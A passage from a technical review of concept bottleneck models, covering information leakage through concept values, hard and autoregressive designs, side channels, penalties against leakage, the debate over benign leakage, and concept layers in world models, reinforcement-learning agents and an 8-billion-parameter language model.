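On the celebrity dataset, where the task was to predict gender, the models with the worst concepts had the best task scores. On the bird dataset, the label-free CBM had hardly any measured leakage but the least accurate concepts of the three models, so low leakage does not guarantee accurate concepts.

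The size of the concept failures should be interpreted with some caution. Meaningless values would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so a score of 0.25 means that the values tend to be higher for birds that lack the attribute. The study attributes the failures to poor labels, but noise alone would pull the scores towards 0.5, not below it. Its abstract also states that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. In the text of the 2026 version, however, concept accuracy correlated strongly with two measures of how cleanly the concepts were separated from one another, while leakage correlated with neither. Checking concept accuracy is therefore still worthwhile where trustworthy labels exist, and it would have revealed the failures in most of the models in this table.

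## Removing leakage, what it costs, and the case for keeping some

Concept values leak because they can carry more information than a yes or a no, and because joint training optimizes the encoder to use that extra capacity for the task. A hard CBM with independent training removes both causes, because the head receives only 0s and 1s and the task loss never reaches the encoder.

### Hard concepts that depend on one another

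Havasi and colleagues' hard models sample 0s and 1s from the encoder's probabilities and average the head's predictions over 200 samples. In the severe-knee example, independent training does not reward the encoder for outputting 0.90 for a spur in one knee and 0.99 in another, and a head trained on 0s and 1s has not learned to distinguish them. The model therefore cannot exceed the 75 per cent accuracy that spurs and narrowing allow.

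A hard value can still leak through its errors, but the more immediate problem is accuracy, which suffers even when the concept set is complete. Separate draws can give an unclear animal both fur and scales, which exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive encoder avoids this by predicting the concepts in a fixed order and taking the values drawn so far into account:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

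Once the model has drawn "yes" for fur, the probability of scales drops to nearly zero. An expert's correction also has to affect concepts the model has already drawn. If an expert reports scales after the model has drawn values for fur, the model weights each draw by the probability it would have given to scales, so draws with fur get almost no weight.

Havasi and colleagues tested this on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "mild hypotension". They counted an example's concepts as correct only if all were right, so their figures are much lower than the usual averages.

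| Model | Hospital: all concepts right (%) | Hospital: task accuracy (%) | Birds: all concepts right (%) | Birds: task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

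With λ at 0.01, the joint model named 82 per cent of the birds correctly but got all 112 attributes right in only one in a thousand photographs. The autoregressive model named birds about as accurately and got every attribute right in four out of five photographs. Supplying true concepts improved the hard models on both datasets and made the sequential and joint soft models worse.

Leakage does not explain every difference in the table. The soft independent model and the plain hard model train their encoders on the same loss, and they have the same concept accuracy on the hospital data. On the birds they differ by 20 points, probably because the hard model made 150 passes through the training data and the soft one made 60. The hard bird models also had a larger task head. At the reported speeds, the autoregressive design also takes about four and a half hours to train on the birds, compared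 with 53 minutes for a soft model.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the fixed order with hidden groups, each with its own typical combination of concepts, such as "black all over". Within a group, the concepts are independent. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to either of two groups. The probability of a black crown is 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, and the probability of a black throat is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The overall probability of a black throat is then 0.5. If an expert confirms that the crown is black, the probabilities of the two groups become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

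On CUB, this model reached 72.4 per cent task accuracy, compared with 67.3 for an ordinary hard CBM and 67.5 for a soft one. After five corrections, it reached 96.9 per cent and the ordinary hard CBM reached 76.8. Hard values therefore need not lower accuracy when the concept set is complete and the encoder can express how concepts relate. The paper reports that the model does not leak, and its binary values do prevent it from encoding extra information in differences such as 0.90 versus 0.99. But its encoder trains partly on the task loss, so training could still shape its concept errors to carry information about the label.

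### A separate path for missing information

No model of the relationships between spurs and narrowing can supply calcification if nobody labelled it. For this case Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units z, 20 of them for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)]

where E is the average over values of z drawn from the image. The first term trains the named concepts on their labels. In the second term the head receives the true concepts c together with z, so the encoder has nothing to gain from hiding information in the named values. In the knee model, an unnamed unit could learn calcification and raise accuracy from 75 to 100 per cent while the value for "spur" continued to mean only a spur.

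Users can also switch the side channel off. A small network then estimates z from the named concepts alone, and the model averages over the likely values. When the researchers trained on only some of the concepts, the model matched a joint soft CBM with the side channel on. With the side channel off, it did as well as a hard model trained without one.

The gap between the two settings gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

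completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

For the knees with two labelled signs, completeness is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. On the birds, completeness reached 1 while the accuracy of a head given true concepts was still rising. Havasi and colleagues explain that some attributes, such as the colour of a hidden belly, help when someone supplies them but are not visible in the photograph. A score of 1 therefore means the image holds no information about the label beyond the concepts, but asking a person for further concepts might still help.

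Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel can also encode the named concepts and so weaken corrections to them. Havasi and colleagues found that interventions were as effective as with a full concept list on the hospital data, but somewhat less effective on the bird data when they had trained on only one or two groups of attributes.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) studies three ways to keep the named and unnamed values separate. One whitens the combined layer, another penalises the covariance between the two sets of values, and the third penalises an estimate of their mutual information. Whitening and the covariance penalty remove only linear relationships. The mutual information penalty covers every kind of relationship, but it can be too strict. Calcification and spurs tend to occur together in real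 patients, so a unit that faithfully encoded calcification would also carry information about spurs, and a strict penalty would distort it.

They also propose a direct test, in which the head receives one part of the bottleneck from a different image. In one of their tasks, the named concept is the photograph's broad category, and there are 20 categories with five classes each. The category alone allows 20 per cent accuracy, so the unnamed units have to supply the rest of the information. If accuracy stays high when the head receives another image's category, the unnamed units must have encoded the category too. When the concept set is complete, the test swaps the unnamed units instead, which should change nothing.

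### Penalising the extra information

A CBM's concept loss requires each concept to be predictable from its value. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds the converse requirement, that the value be predictable from the concept. Its minimal CBM is designed to reduce I(Ĉⱼ; X | Cⱼ) to zero, which would mean that the image gives no further information about a value once the true concept is known.

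For yes-or-no concepts the method is simple. The encoder computes a number for each concept, training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the extra loss is

γ × Σⱼ (valueⱼ − targetⱼ)² / 2

where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the encoder signals calcification by giving spurs a value of 3.4 when calcification is present and 2.6 when it is absent. The penalty is only 0.08, but the noise hides most of the difference, so the best possible guess from one such value is right about 66 per cent of the time. Raising that to 98 per cent would take values of about 5 and 1, which carry a penalty 25 times as large. The noise therefore stops the encoder from preserving its code while shrinking the gap between the values, which a high λ still allows.

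To measure the remaining leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors out of the concept list. They then took the uncertainty about those factors that remains once the true concepts are known, and calculated how much of it the model's values removed. The table gives this leakage score, followed by task accuracy, both in per cent. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

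| Model | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Hard autoregressive CBM | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

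On the two artificial datasets, a strong penalty removed all the measured leakage and concept accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. On the bird dataset, concept accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent. Correcting concepts helped minimal CBMs more reliably than standard CBMs, whose error sometimes increased when several concepts were corrected.

The leakage scores can mislead in two cases. The autoregressive model appears as leaky as the standard one because the researchers measured its values before rounding, but its head receives only the rounded values. On 3dshapes, the minimal CBM with a weak penalty has a low leakage score of 2.5 and perfect task accuracy. The task is to name the object's shape, and the concepts are nearly useless for that, as the hard model's 29.7 per cent accuracy shows, so the minimal CBM's values evidently still encoded the shape. The score doesn't reflect this because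 it covers the colours of the floor and wall. A model can therefore score low on some missing factors and still leak nearly all of the label.

On CIFAR-10 even the strong penalty hardly reduced the score. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that whether leakage can be completely removed on varied images depends on how capable the network is. The form of the penalty suggests another reason. If an image leaves the encoder 70 per cent sure of a concept, the value with the lowest expected penalty is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, which still reveals how sure the encoder was. Anything that makes a concept harder to see can leak in this way. This fits the results, since the encoders were right about every concept on the artificial images and about 85 per cent of them on CIFAR-10. In CBM-Bench, too, a minimal CBM scored 72 per cent on a dataset where the true concepts allow a maximum of about 12 per cent,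 while the hard models stayed within that limit.

The penalty also does not improve grounding. A wing-colour value looked up from the species is perfectly predictable from CUB's species-level labels, so it incurs no penalty.

### Limiting which concepts a prediction can use

Post-hoc CBMs that use a vision-language model have a different problem, because their task heads can rebuild the original activations from a long enough list of meaningless concepts. To address this, *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) replaces the single concept layer with a tree. It groups classes that CLIP represents as similar and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts. A photograph of a cat might go from "animal" to "domesticated" to "cat". If the probabilities along the way are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the model gives "cat" their product, 0.68. An ordinary post-hoc CBM used "vehicle body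 paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat, but in the tree those concepts belong to the vehicle branch.

The tree makes meaningless concepts less useful because the concepts listed at one branching point cannot help at another. If the activations have d dimensions, about d random concepts are enough for a flat model, but a tree with m branching points needs about d at each, or m × d in total. Wang and Paschke compared the two designs with equal numbers of concepts and four branching points in each tree.

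| Images | Concepts | Flat model (%) | Tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random phrases | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relevant | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Birds | Random phrases | 52.2 | 47.1 |
| Birds | Relevant | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | Random phrases | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | Relevant | 69.9 | 70.8 |

The tree leaves less room for leakage but does not eliminate it. With relevant concepts it lost no accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it used an average of 7 concepts per class instead of 57. But with random phrases it still reached 76.5 per cent accuracy on a task where guessing would reach 10 per cent, and on TinyImageNet random phrases were only 6 points worse than relevant concepts. With four times as many random phrases, the tree did about as well as the flat model.

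The concept values are still CLIP's similarity scores, which brings grounding problems. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, the model activated "orange streaks", which the bird did not have. The model's path also began at "Songbirds & Passerines", although kingfishers are not passerines. Wang and Paschke acknowledge that the fixed tree assumes a hierarchy of classes, which many tasks lack.

### Why a leak-free model must lose accuracy

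When the concept list is incomplete, lost accuracy follows from the definition of leakage. For any CBM,

I(Y; Ĉ) ≤ I(Y; C, Ĉ) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; Ĉ | C)

The last term is the leakage. If it is zero, the model's concept values contain no more information about the label than the true concepts do. The image contains a further I(Y; X | C), which is above zero whenever the concept set is incomplete, but the head cannot use it. Accuracy may fall by less than this suggests, because extra information does not always change the best guess. But whatever its architecture or loss, a leak-free model cannot be more accurate than the best possible predictor based on the true concepts.

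The MPI3D and 3dshapes results in the table of minimal CBMs show that removing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop should not count against their model, since it shows that the predictions no longer rely on information outside the named concepts. That defence is reasonable if the purpose is explanation, but the model gets the shape wrong 70 per cent of the time, which matters to someone who needs to know it.

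*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds an information penalty to several kinds of CBM and reports both less leakage and higher accuracy, which seems to contradict the argument that removing leakage lowers accuracy. On CUB, a soft joint CBM improved from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent and a hard independent one from 64.4 to about 69. On animal photographs the effect was mixed, and the hard independent model fell from 83.6 to 82.3 per cent with one version of the penalty. However, CUB's full concept list is complete, so removing leakage there need not lower accuracy, and a penalty can help simply by reducing overfitting. The penalty also limits the total information that the concept values hold about the image, while the rest of the loss rewards information about the label, so a value that leaked the label compactly would satisfy both.

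### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leak-free model loses accuracy and concludes that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage.

The case for keeping some leakage assumes that concept sets are normally incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that asking a language model for more concepts does not solve this, because label-free CBMs still trail ordinary networks in the original paper's tests. These models also need concepts that people can put into words and a vision-language model that knows the field, which specialised tasks often lack. User studies suggest that people rarely want to give up accuracy for a better explanation. If all this is right, a practical CBM has to let through some information that its concepts do not name.

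The next premise is that interventions can still work in a leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga compared leaky models on a version of CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. Concept embedding models and hybrids with a small side channel responded to corrections about as well as an independent CBM, or better. Other leaky models, including joint CBMs with logits and hybrids with a large side channel, hardly responded. In the models that responded well, a correction did not overwrite the leaked information, and training had in some way prepared the head for corrected values.

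This leads to a definition. Suppose that what the head receives for concept i has two parts, C̄ᵢ, which an intervention replaces, and Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. R stands for all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i for every concept except i. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts hold all the information about the label that the named concepts lack.
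- *Localisation:* I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What concept i contributes to the prediction is in the part that an intervention replaces.

In the leaking knee model, a radiologist who confirmed a spur erased the only sign that calcification was absent. If "spur" is instead a plain 0 or 1 and a separate number encodes calcification, she can enter the true values for every knee and accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

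This model satisfies sufficiency but not localisation as written. For the spur, the left side of the formula is 0.5 bits and the right side is 0.31 bits, because a spur is more informative about severity when calcification is already known. The two sides match if both are conditioned on the residual information, so the idea still holds, but the published formula can exclude the kind of model it is meant to describe.

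The last step is a way to train for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss that the model incurs when every concept has its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with all concepts set to c), y)

With the concepts already correct, the model can lower this loss only through the residual parts. For a sufficiently flexible head, the smallest achievable loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

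The first term does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises I(Y; R | C), which is what sufficiency requires. In the knee example, the loss falls from 0.5 bits to zero as the residual learns calcification. The proof assumes that interventions are already localised. Adding the loss to a concept embedding model lengthened training by only about 10 per cent.

The loss does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, an ordinary network was trained without a concept loss, but with 22 of its units overwritten by true concept values when computing L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections. When they were not overwritten, those units predicted their concepts with an average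 AUROC of 0.81, well above chance but below the 0.94 that models with a concept loss reached on the same birds.

Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal is closer to the work it criticises than its title suggests. The second term in Havasi and colleagues' side-channel loss is also a task loss with true concepts. Both would give missing information a place of its own, but Havasi and colleagues present the side channel as a cure for leakage, while Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a channel as a form of leakage. The practical difference is that Espinosa Zarlenga also keeps the ordinary joint loss, under which the named values may continue to leak.

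### The test on 22 bird concepts

The main evidence comes from comparing an independent CBM, which serves as the leak-free model, with a hybrid that has 500 unnamed units and was trained with the extra loss. Both had the same 22 bird concepts and a linear task head.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 73.3 |
| Average concept AUROC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

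The hybrid also stayed ahead as the researcher corrected concepts. To see whether the hybrid and the independent CBM used concepts similarly, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models' lists shared 4.31 inputs on average, even though the hybrid's head had 522 inputs. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

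These results show that a model can leak heavily, predict its concepts well and still respond to corrections. The trend held on four other tasks, with some exceptions. On scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images per class, the hybrid also needed 75 per cent of its unnamed units randomly disabled during training to limit memorisation. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, joint CBMs without a residual part beat the independent model at first but lost accuracy as corrections erased their leaked information.

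The results are weaker evidence about whether the hybrid is as interpretable as the independent CBM. We would expect equal concept AUROC whether or not the model leaks, because the unnamed units can carry the extra information. The overlap in weights excludes the other 517 inputs, and hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. Weights also depend on scale. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten and dividing its weight by ten changes no prediction, but it can remove the unit from the top five. Zabounidis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which the head receives the unnamed units of a different bird. Given the 26-point gap in accuracy, many predictions would probably change.

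Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that these are proxies and replies that critics use the same ones. The paper argues that nobody can test the claim that leakage reduces interpretability without an agreed definition of interpretability. But one part of that claim can be tested, namely whether the concept values determine the prediction. Two birds with the same 22 values always get the same prediction in a hard CBM without a side channel, but may get different ones in the hybrid. The paper also argues that an incomplete concept set prevents even a leak-free model from fully explaining its predictions, but this confuses the prediction with the bird's actual species. The concepts cannot fully explain the species, but they do fully explain what a leak-free model predicts, including its mistakes.

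The argument is weakest on safety. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside on the grounds that all neural networks learn shortcuts. Yet sufficiency requires the residual to preserve everything in the image that helps to predict the label, including accidental clues. If every black-billed cuckoo in the training photographs sits on a forest path, the path contributes to I(Y; X | C), and the extra loss rewards the model for using it. Leakage that is benign on the training data can therefore cause errors when the backgrounds change. A leak-free head has no direct access to the background, although its encoder may still predict a concept from it.

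### Which uses suit which model

The argument against leakage is strongest where people rely on the concept values as a full account of the decision. A lender may have to show that its model uses only income, debts and payment history, and an unnamed unit could encode the applicant's postcode. A researcher who uses a CBM to find out whether tremors predict Parkinson's disease needs a tremor value that contains only information about tremors. For these uses, hard concepts without a side channel are the better choice, and low accuracy is useful because it suggests that the concept list lacks something important. A proof stated in terms of named concepts also calls for this kind of model, since it would have to account for any unnamed path as a further input.

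Espinosa Zarlenga's case fits a tool that helps someone make a prediction they will be judged on. A radiologist who wants the most accurate grade, and wants the model to use her judgment about a bone spur, has little reason to prefer a model that does not use calcification. She can accept a partial explanation as long as she knows it is partial. Before relying on such a model, the hospital should check that correcting each concept has the expected effect, and test the model on images from other hospitals, where accidental clues are likely to differ.

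A side channel that users can switch off partly serves both purposes. The hospital could grade each knee with the channel on and again with it off, then send the cases where the grades differ to a radiologist, since unnamed information changed the grade in those cases.

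## Concept bottlenecks in world models, control policies and language models

A bird classifier handles each photograph separately. A world model with an incomplete view, as *World Models* (2026) explains, has to infer its state from the history of observations and actions. This state serves as the model's memory, so extra information leaked into a concept value can also affect predictions long after the image that produced it.

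### A leak over two steps

Suppose a world model's entire memory is its value for one concept, "van ahead". Every drive has a van, and half of the drives also have a child who walks behind the van at step 1, is out of sight at step 2 and steps into the road at step 3.

1. At step 1, the encoder outputs 0.99 if the image shows the child and 0.90 if it does not.
2. At step 2, the image is the same in both kinds of drive, and the model carries the earlier value forward.
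3. The model predicts a pedestrian at step 3 if the value is above 0.95.

Every prediction is correct, and the model's concept value rounds to the correct "yes" at both steps. The true concept value is always 1, so it contains no information about the child, but the model's value contains one bit of information about the child.

A check of step 2 by itself could miss the leak. Leakage cannot exceed what the input adds to the true concepts, and the image at step 2 adds nothing. For a model with memory, however, the input is the whole history:

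I(Y; Ĉ₂ | C₁, C₂) ≤ I(Y; X₁, X₂ | C₁, C₂)

Here Y is whether a pedestrian appears at step 3, and both sides equal 1 bit.

Memory also complicates interventions. If a safety driver sets the van's value to 1 at step 2 to confirm it, the model predicts a pedestrian in every drive. If the model has a second, unnamed memory that already stored the child at step 1, the same correction may have no effect.

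Even tiny leaks can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the concept value at each step gives a clue about the same hidden fact, the clue is right 60 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. One clue carries only 0.03 bits, but a model that stored the clues and took a majority vote would be right about 85 per cent of the time after 25 steps and 98 per cent after 101.

A driving model should remember the child, so the defect is that its concept list has no name for a person who is out of sight. A world model's concept set is complete only if it covers everything in the past that bears on any later prediction, so Espinosa Zarlenga's point that incomplete sets are the norm applies even more strongly here. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses concepts automatically and bounds how well an agent can perform with the chosen subset. It draws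 on the theory of state abstraction, which studies when an agent can safely treat different situations as the same. Such a bound limits how much performance the agent loses because of missing concepts, but it does not stop an encoder from passing on the missing information through the chosen ones.

### A concept layer inside a world model

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) added a concept layer to DreamerV3, a world model that trains its policy on imagined sequences of events, to help robots adapt. When a drone that follows cars has to start following other drones, retraining can erase what its network learned about roads, even though that knowledge is still correct. Balloch expected separate, named concepts to protect this knowledge.

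At each time step t, the model works as follows.

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers, z_t.
2. A recurrent network, which updates its own output from step to step, supplies a summary of the past, h_t.
3. The concept layer receives both. For each of k concepts it computes an embedding of m numbers, in the same way as a concept embedding model. It also computes one more vector of the same length, the residual, for everything that has no name.
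4. All m(k + 1) numbers go to the policy and to the modules that reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues.

The residual is a side channel, because the policy and prediction modules receive it directly and no concept label constrains it. Balloch included it on purpose, since nobody can list everything that matters in a robot's surroundings. The embeddings can also carry details beyond the named concepts. The memory h_t is another route, since it comes before the concept layer. Balloch does not list the recurrent network among the parts that receive the concept vectors, so information can apparently pass from one step to the next without going through a named concept.

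Training penalises overlap between the residual and the concept embeddings by adding the average size of their inner products to the loss. This makes the vectors perpendicular, but not necessarily independent. Suppose the embedding for "bowl" is (1, 0) when a bowl is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, while the residual is (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the same cases. The inner product is always zero, but the residual alone is enough to tell whether there is a bowl.

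Balloch tested the model on a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. Pre-training used 50 demonstrations of each of 90 tasks. Most of the concepts were about whether a particular object, such as a bowl or cup, was in the scene. Average concept accuracy was 91.9 per cent, which is hard to judge without knowing how often each object appeared.

The reconstructed images are more informative about leakage. Balloch reports that they reproduced the main objects faithfully, and takes this as a sign that the concept layer did little harm. But a label that records only whether a bowl is present doesn't specify where it is, so if the bowl appears in the right place, its position must have come through the embeddings or the residual.

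Balloch compared how well the model adapted with two versions that had the same architecture but no concept labels. The labelled model adapted more efficiently when the target object changed, or when another object blocked or unblocked the arm's path. When only the starting position of the object or the robot changed, all three adapted about equally well. The labelled model's embeddings for concepts unrelated to the change also stayed closer to their original values. These results support the claim that concept labels help preserve knowledge, but they don't show that each embedding contains only its own concept. Balloch also set out to test interventions, but the chapter reports no results for them.

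### Agents that act on their concepts

A policy can have a concept bottleneck without a world model. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of game-playing agents that first estimate concepts and then choose actions using only those estimates. The agents learn both steps jointly by minimizing the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus the concept loss weighted by λ.

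In a cooking game, two agents fetch tomatoes, fill pots and deliver soup. The concepts include each agent's position and orientation, what it is carrying, and the progress of the pot. But each agent receives only its own position and orientation and an image of the 5-by-5 block of cells around it, and the network Grupen describes has no memory. It has to estimate concepts outside that block from correlated clues, so its values for them cannot be fully grounded.

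Grupen used interventions to test whether the agents had learned to cooperate. In one team, an agent collected tomatoes while its partner handled the dishes. Overwriting the agents' estimates about each other made this team's reward collapse. In another team, the agents cooked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same intervention did not reduce their reward.

When Grupen overwrote the cooperating team's estimates one at a time, only the partner's orientation mattered to the reward. Agents trained without an orientation concept depended instead on whether the partner was carrying soup. Grupen concludes that the agents rely on narrow, brittle conventions, but leakage could also explain the pattern. The part that chooses actions receives unrounded orientation scores, and small differences between these scores could have come to encode the partner's next action during joint training.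 To test whether unfamiliar inputs caused the drop in reward, Grupen substituted scores that the agents normally produced. The reward still fell, but replacing the scores would also erase any leaked information.

Another experiment in the cooking game addresses leakage more directly. Grupen stopped the reward signal from changing the concept encoder, which makes training resemble the sequential scheme. The final reward was about the same, so the agents did not need joint training to do well. This suggests that their performance did not depend on the reward signal distorting the concepts, but soft concept values can leak information under sequential training too.

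The second experiment used Clean Up, a game about shared resources in which the concepts include the positions of the nearest apple and the nearest pollution. When Grupen replaced every concept estimate with its true value at every step, the reward fell very slightly. Grupen takes this to mean that some leakage may exist but that the agents mostly encode the real concepts. That interpretation is fair, but the test is no more conclusive than it is for image classifiers. Leaked information may have little effect on the reward in this game, so a small drop does not rule out a larger leak.

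With λ up to 0.5, the agents earned as much reward as agents without a bottleneck. With λ at 5 or above, the reward fell to zero in every environment except the easiest kitchen. Grupen also cites the equal reward at low λ as evidence that the concept set was sufficient. This evidence is weak when the concept values are soft, as the soft image classifiers on PartImageNet showed.

### The Pong agent and the opponent's paddle

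An agent can also go wrong when its concept values are exact. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents for nine Atari games. The agents receive each object's position, size and colour from the game's working memory, so training cannot distort these values. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a decision tree that people can follow then replaces the network. The inputs include each object's previous position, so the agents' short memory also consists of named quantities.

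These agents scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks on all nine games. In Pong, however, the decision tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball, so their heights have a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent did no better than random play. Ordinary deep agents failed in the same way, although maps of which pixels mattered to them had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Removing the opponent from the concept list produced an agent that could play both versions.

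The value for the opponent's height was correct, leaked nothing and came from the right object, but the policy had learned to rely on the wrong concept. A sound concept link does not make a policy safe, though here it made the fault easy to find and repair. The policy's high score in the ordinary game had not revealed the fault.

Cameras do not provide exact coordinates, so Delfosse and colleagues imitated a real detector by making 5 per cent of detections fail and adding random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

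### A world model made only of concepts

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) removes both the residual and the hidden memory. The model's state consists entirely of concept values between 0 and 1, such as "the agent is in cell (1, 2)" and "there is a wall in cell (1, 3)". An encoder computes these values from an image, and a fixed set of logical rules then predicts the next state. Under one rule, an agent in cell (1, 2) that moves right will be in cell (1, 3) at the next step if there is no wall there.

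Only the encoder learns, and it receives no labels for individual concepts. Its training signal comes from three sources:

- a few yes-or-no labels for each whole episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal
- rules that must always hold, for example that an agent and a wall cannot share a cell
- agreement between the state that the rules predict and the state that the encoder computes from the next image.

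An encoder can learn to satisfy rules without learning the right concepts. For example, one rule is that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall on its right. An encoder that never detects an agent always satisfies this rule. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by letting the rule change the value for "wall" but not the value for "agent".

The researchers tested the model on two grid games. In Ice Slider, the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge. In Two Rooms, it has to avoid lava and press a button to open a door on the way to the goal. The encoder recognised almost all concepts perfectly, and did only slightly worse in Two Rooms with as few as 50 training episodes. For comparison, they trained LeWorldModel (LeWM), an ordinary neural world model, and fitted a linear probe to its activations using true concept labels. The probe did as well as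 the encoder on single images, but its accuracy fell as LeWM predicted further into the future.

The next table shows the percentage of test cases in which each model's plan reached the goal.

| Test | Concept model (%) | LeWM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100.0 | 69.1 |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest solution | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| Two Rooms, with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9 | 7.2 |

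LeWM had some advantages, including a reward signal at every frame and a new observation of the game after every five moves. But it had to learn how each game works, while the concept model received complete and correct rules. The concept model was also given new rules for the moving door, while LeWM was not retrained. The results show that an accurate encoder combined with correct rules stays accurate over many steps, but not that a predictor could learn equally good rules from concept values alone.

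Correct rules were also not enough to give the concepts their intended meanings. The successful encoder combined truth values by multiplying them. When the researchers used the smallest value instead, with the same rules and labels, the encoder failed to learn the concepts at every training size. They suggest that the learning signal was too sparse, because training corrects only the smallest value in each combination.

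The design prevents several kinds of leakage. Its predictor has no adjustable weights, so it cannot learn to decode a private signal in the concept values, and the model has no memory outside its named concepts. However, the design relies on the strong assumptions that the rules are complete, that nothing happens at random, and that each image shows everything that matters. The child behind the van violates the last assumption. Andreoni and colleagues propose adding learned, continuous parts to the state for what the rules do not cover, which would again let information bypass the named concepts. They also warn that weaker rules may allow reasoning shortcuts.

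### Language models with a concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with a concept layer. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes how the layer works. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* justifies the approach on the familiar grounds that probes can detect information a model never uses.

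A language model computes a hidden state h for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and uses it to score every token that could appear in the text. The concept layer replaces h with a sum:

h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ

The number kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of a named concept such as "legal" or "apology", and Kᵢ is a vector that the model learns for that concept. The second sum represents concepts that the model discovers without labels in the same way. The finished model, Steerling-8B, has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 discovered ones and a residual for the rest, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. After training, the company infers what a discovered concept represents from the words its vector favours, so the names of these concepts are post-hoc interpretations.

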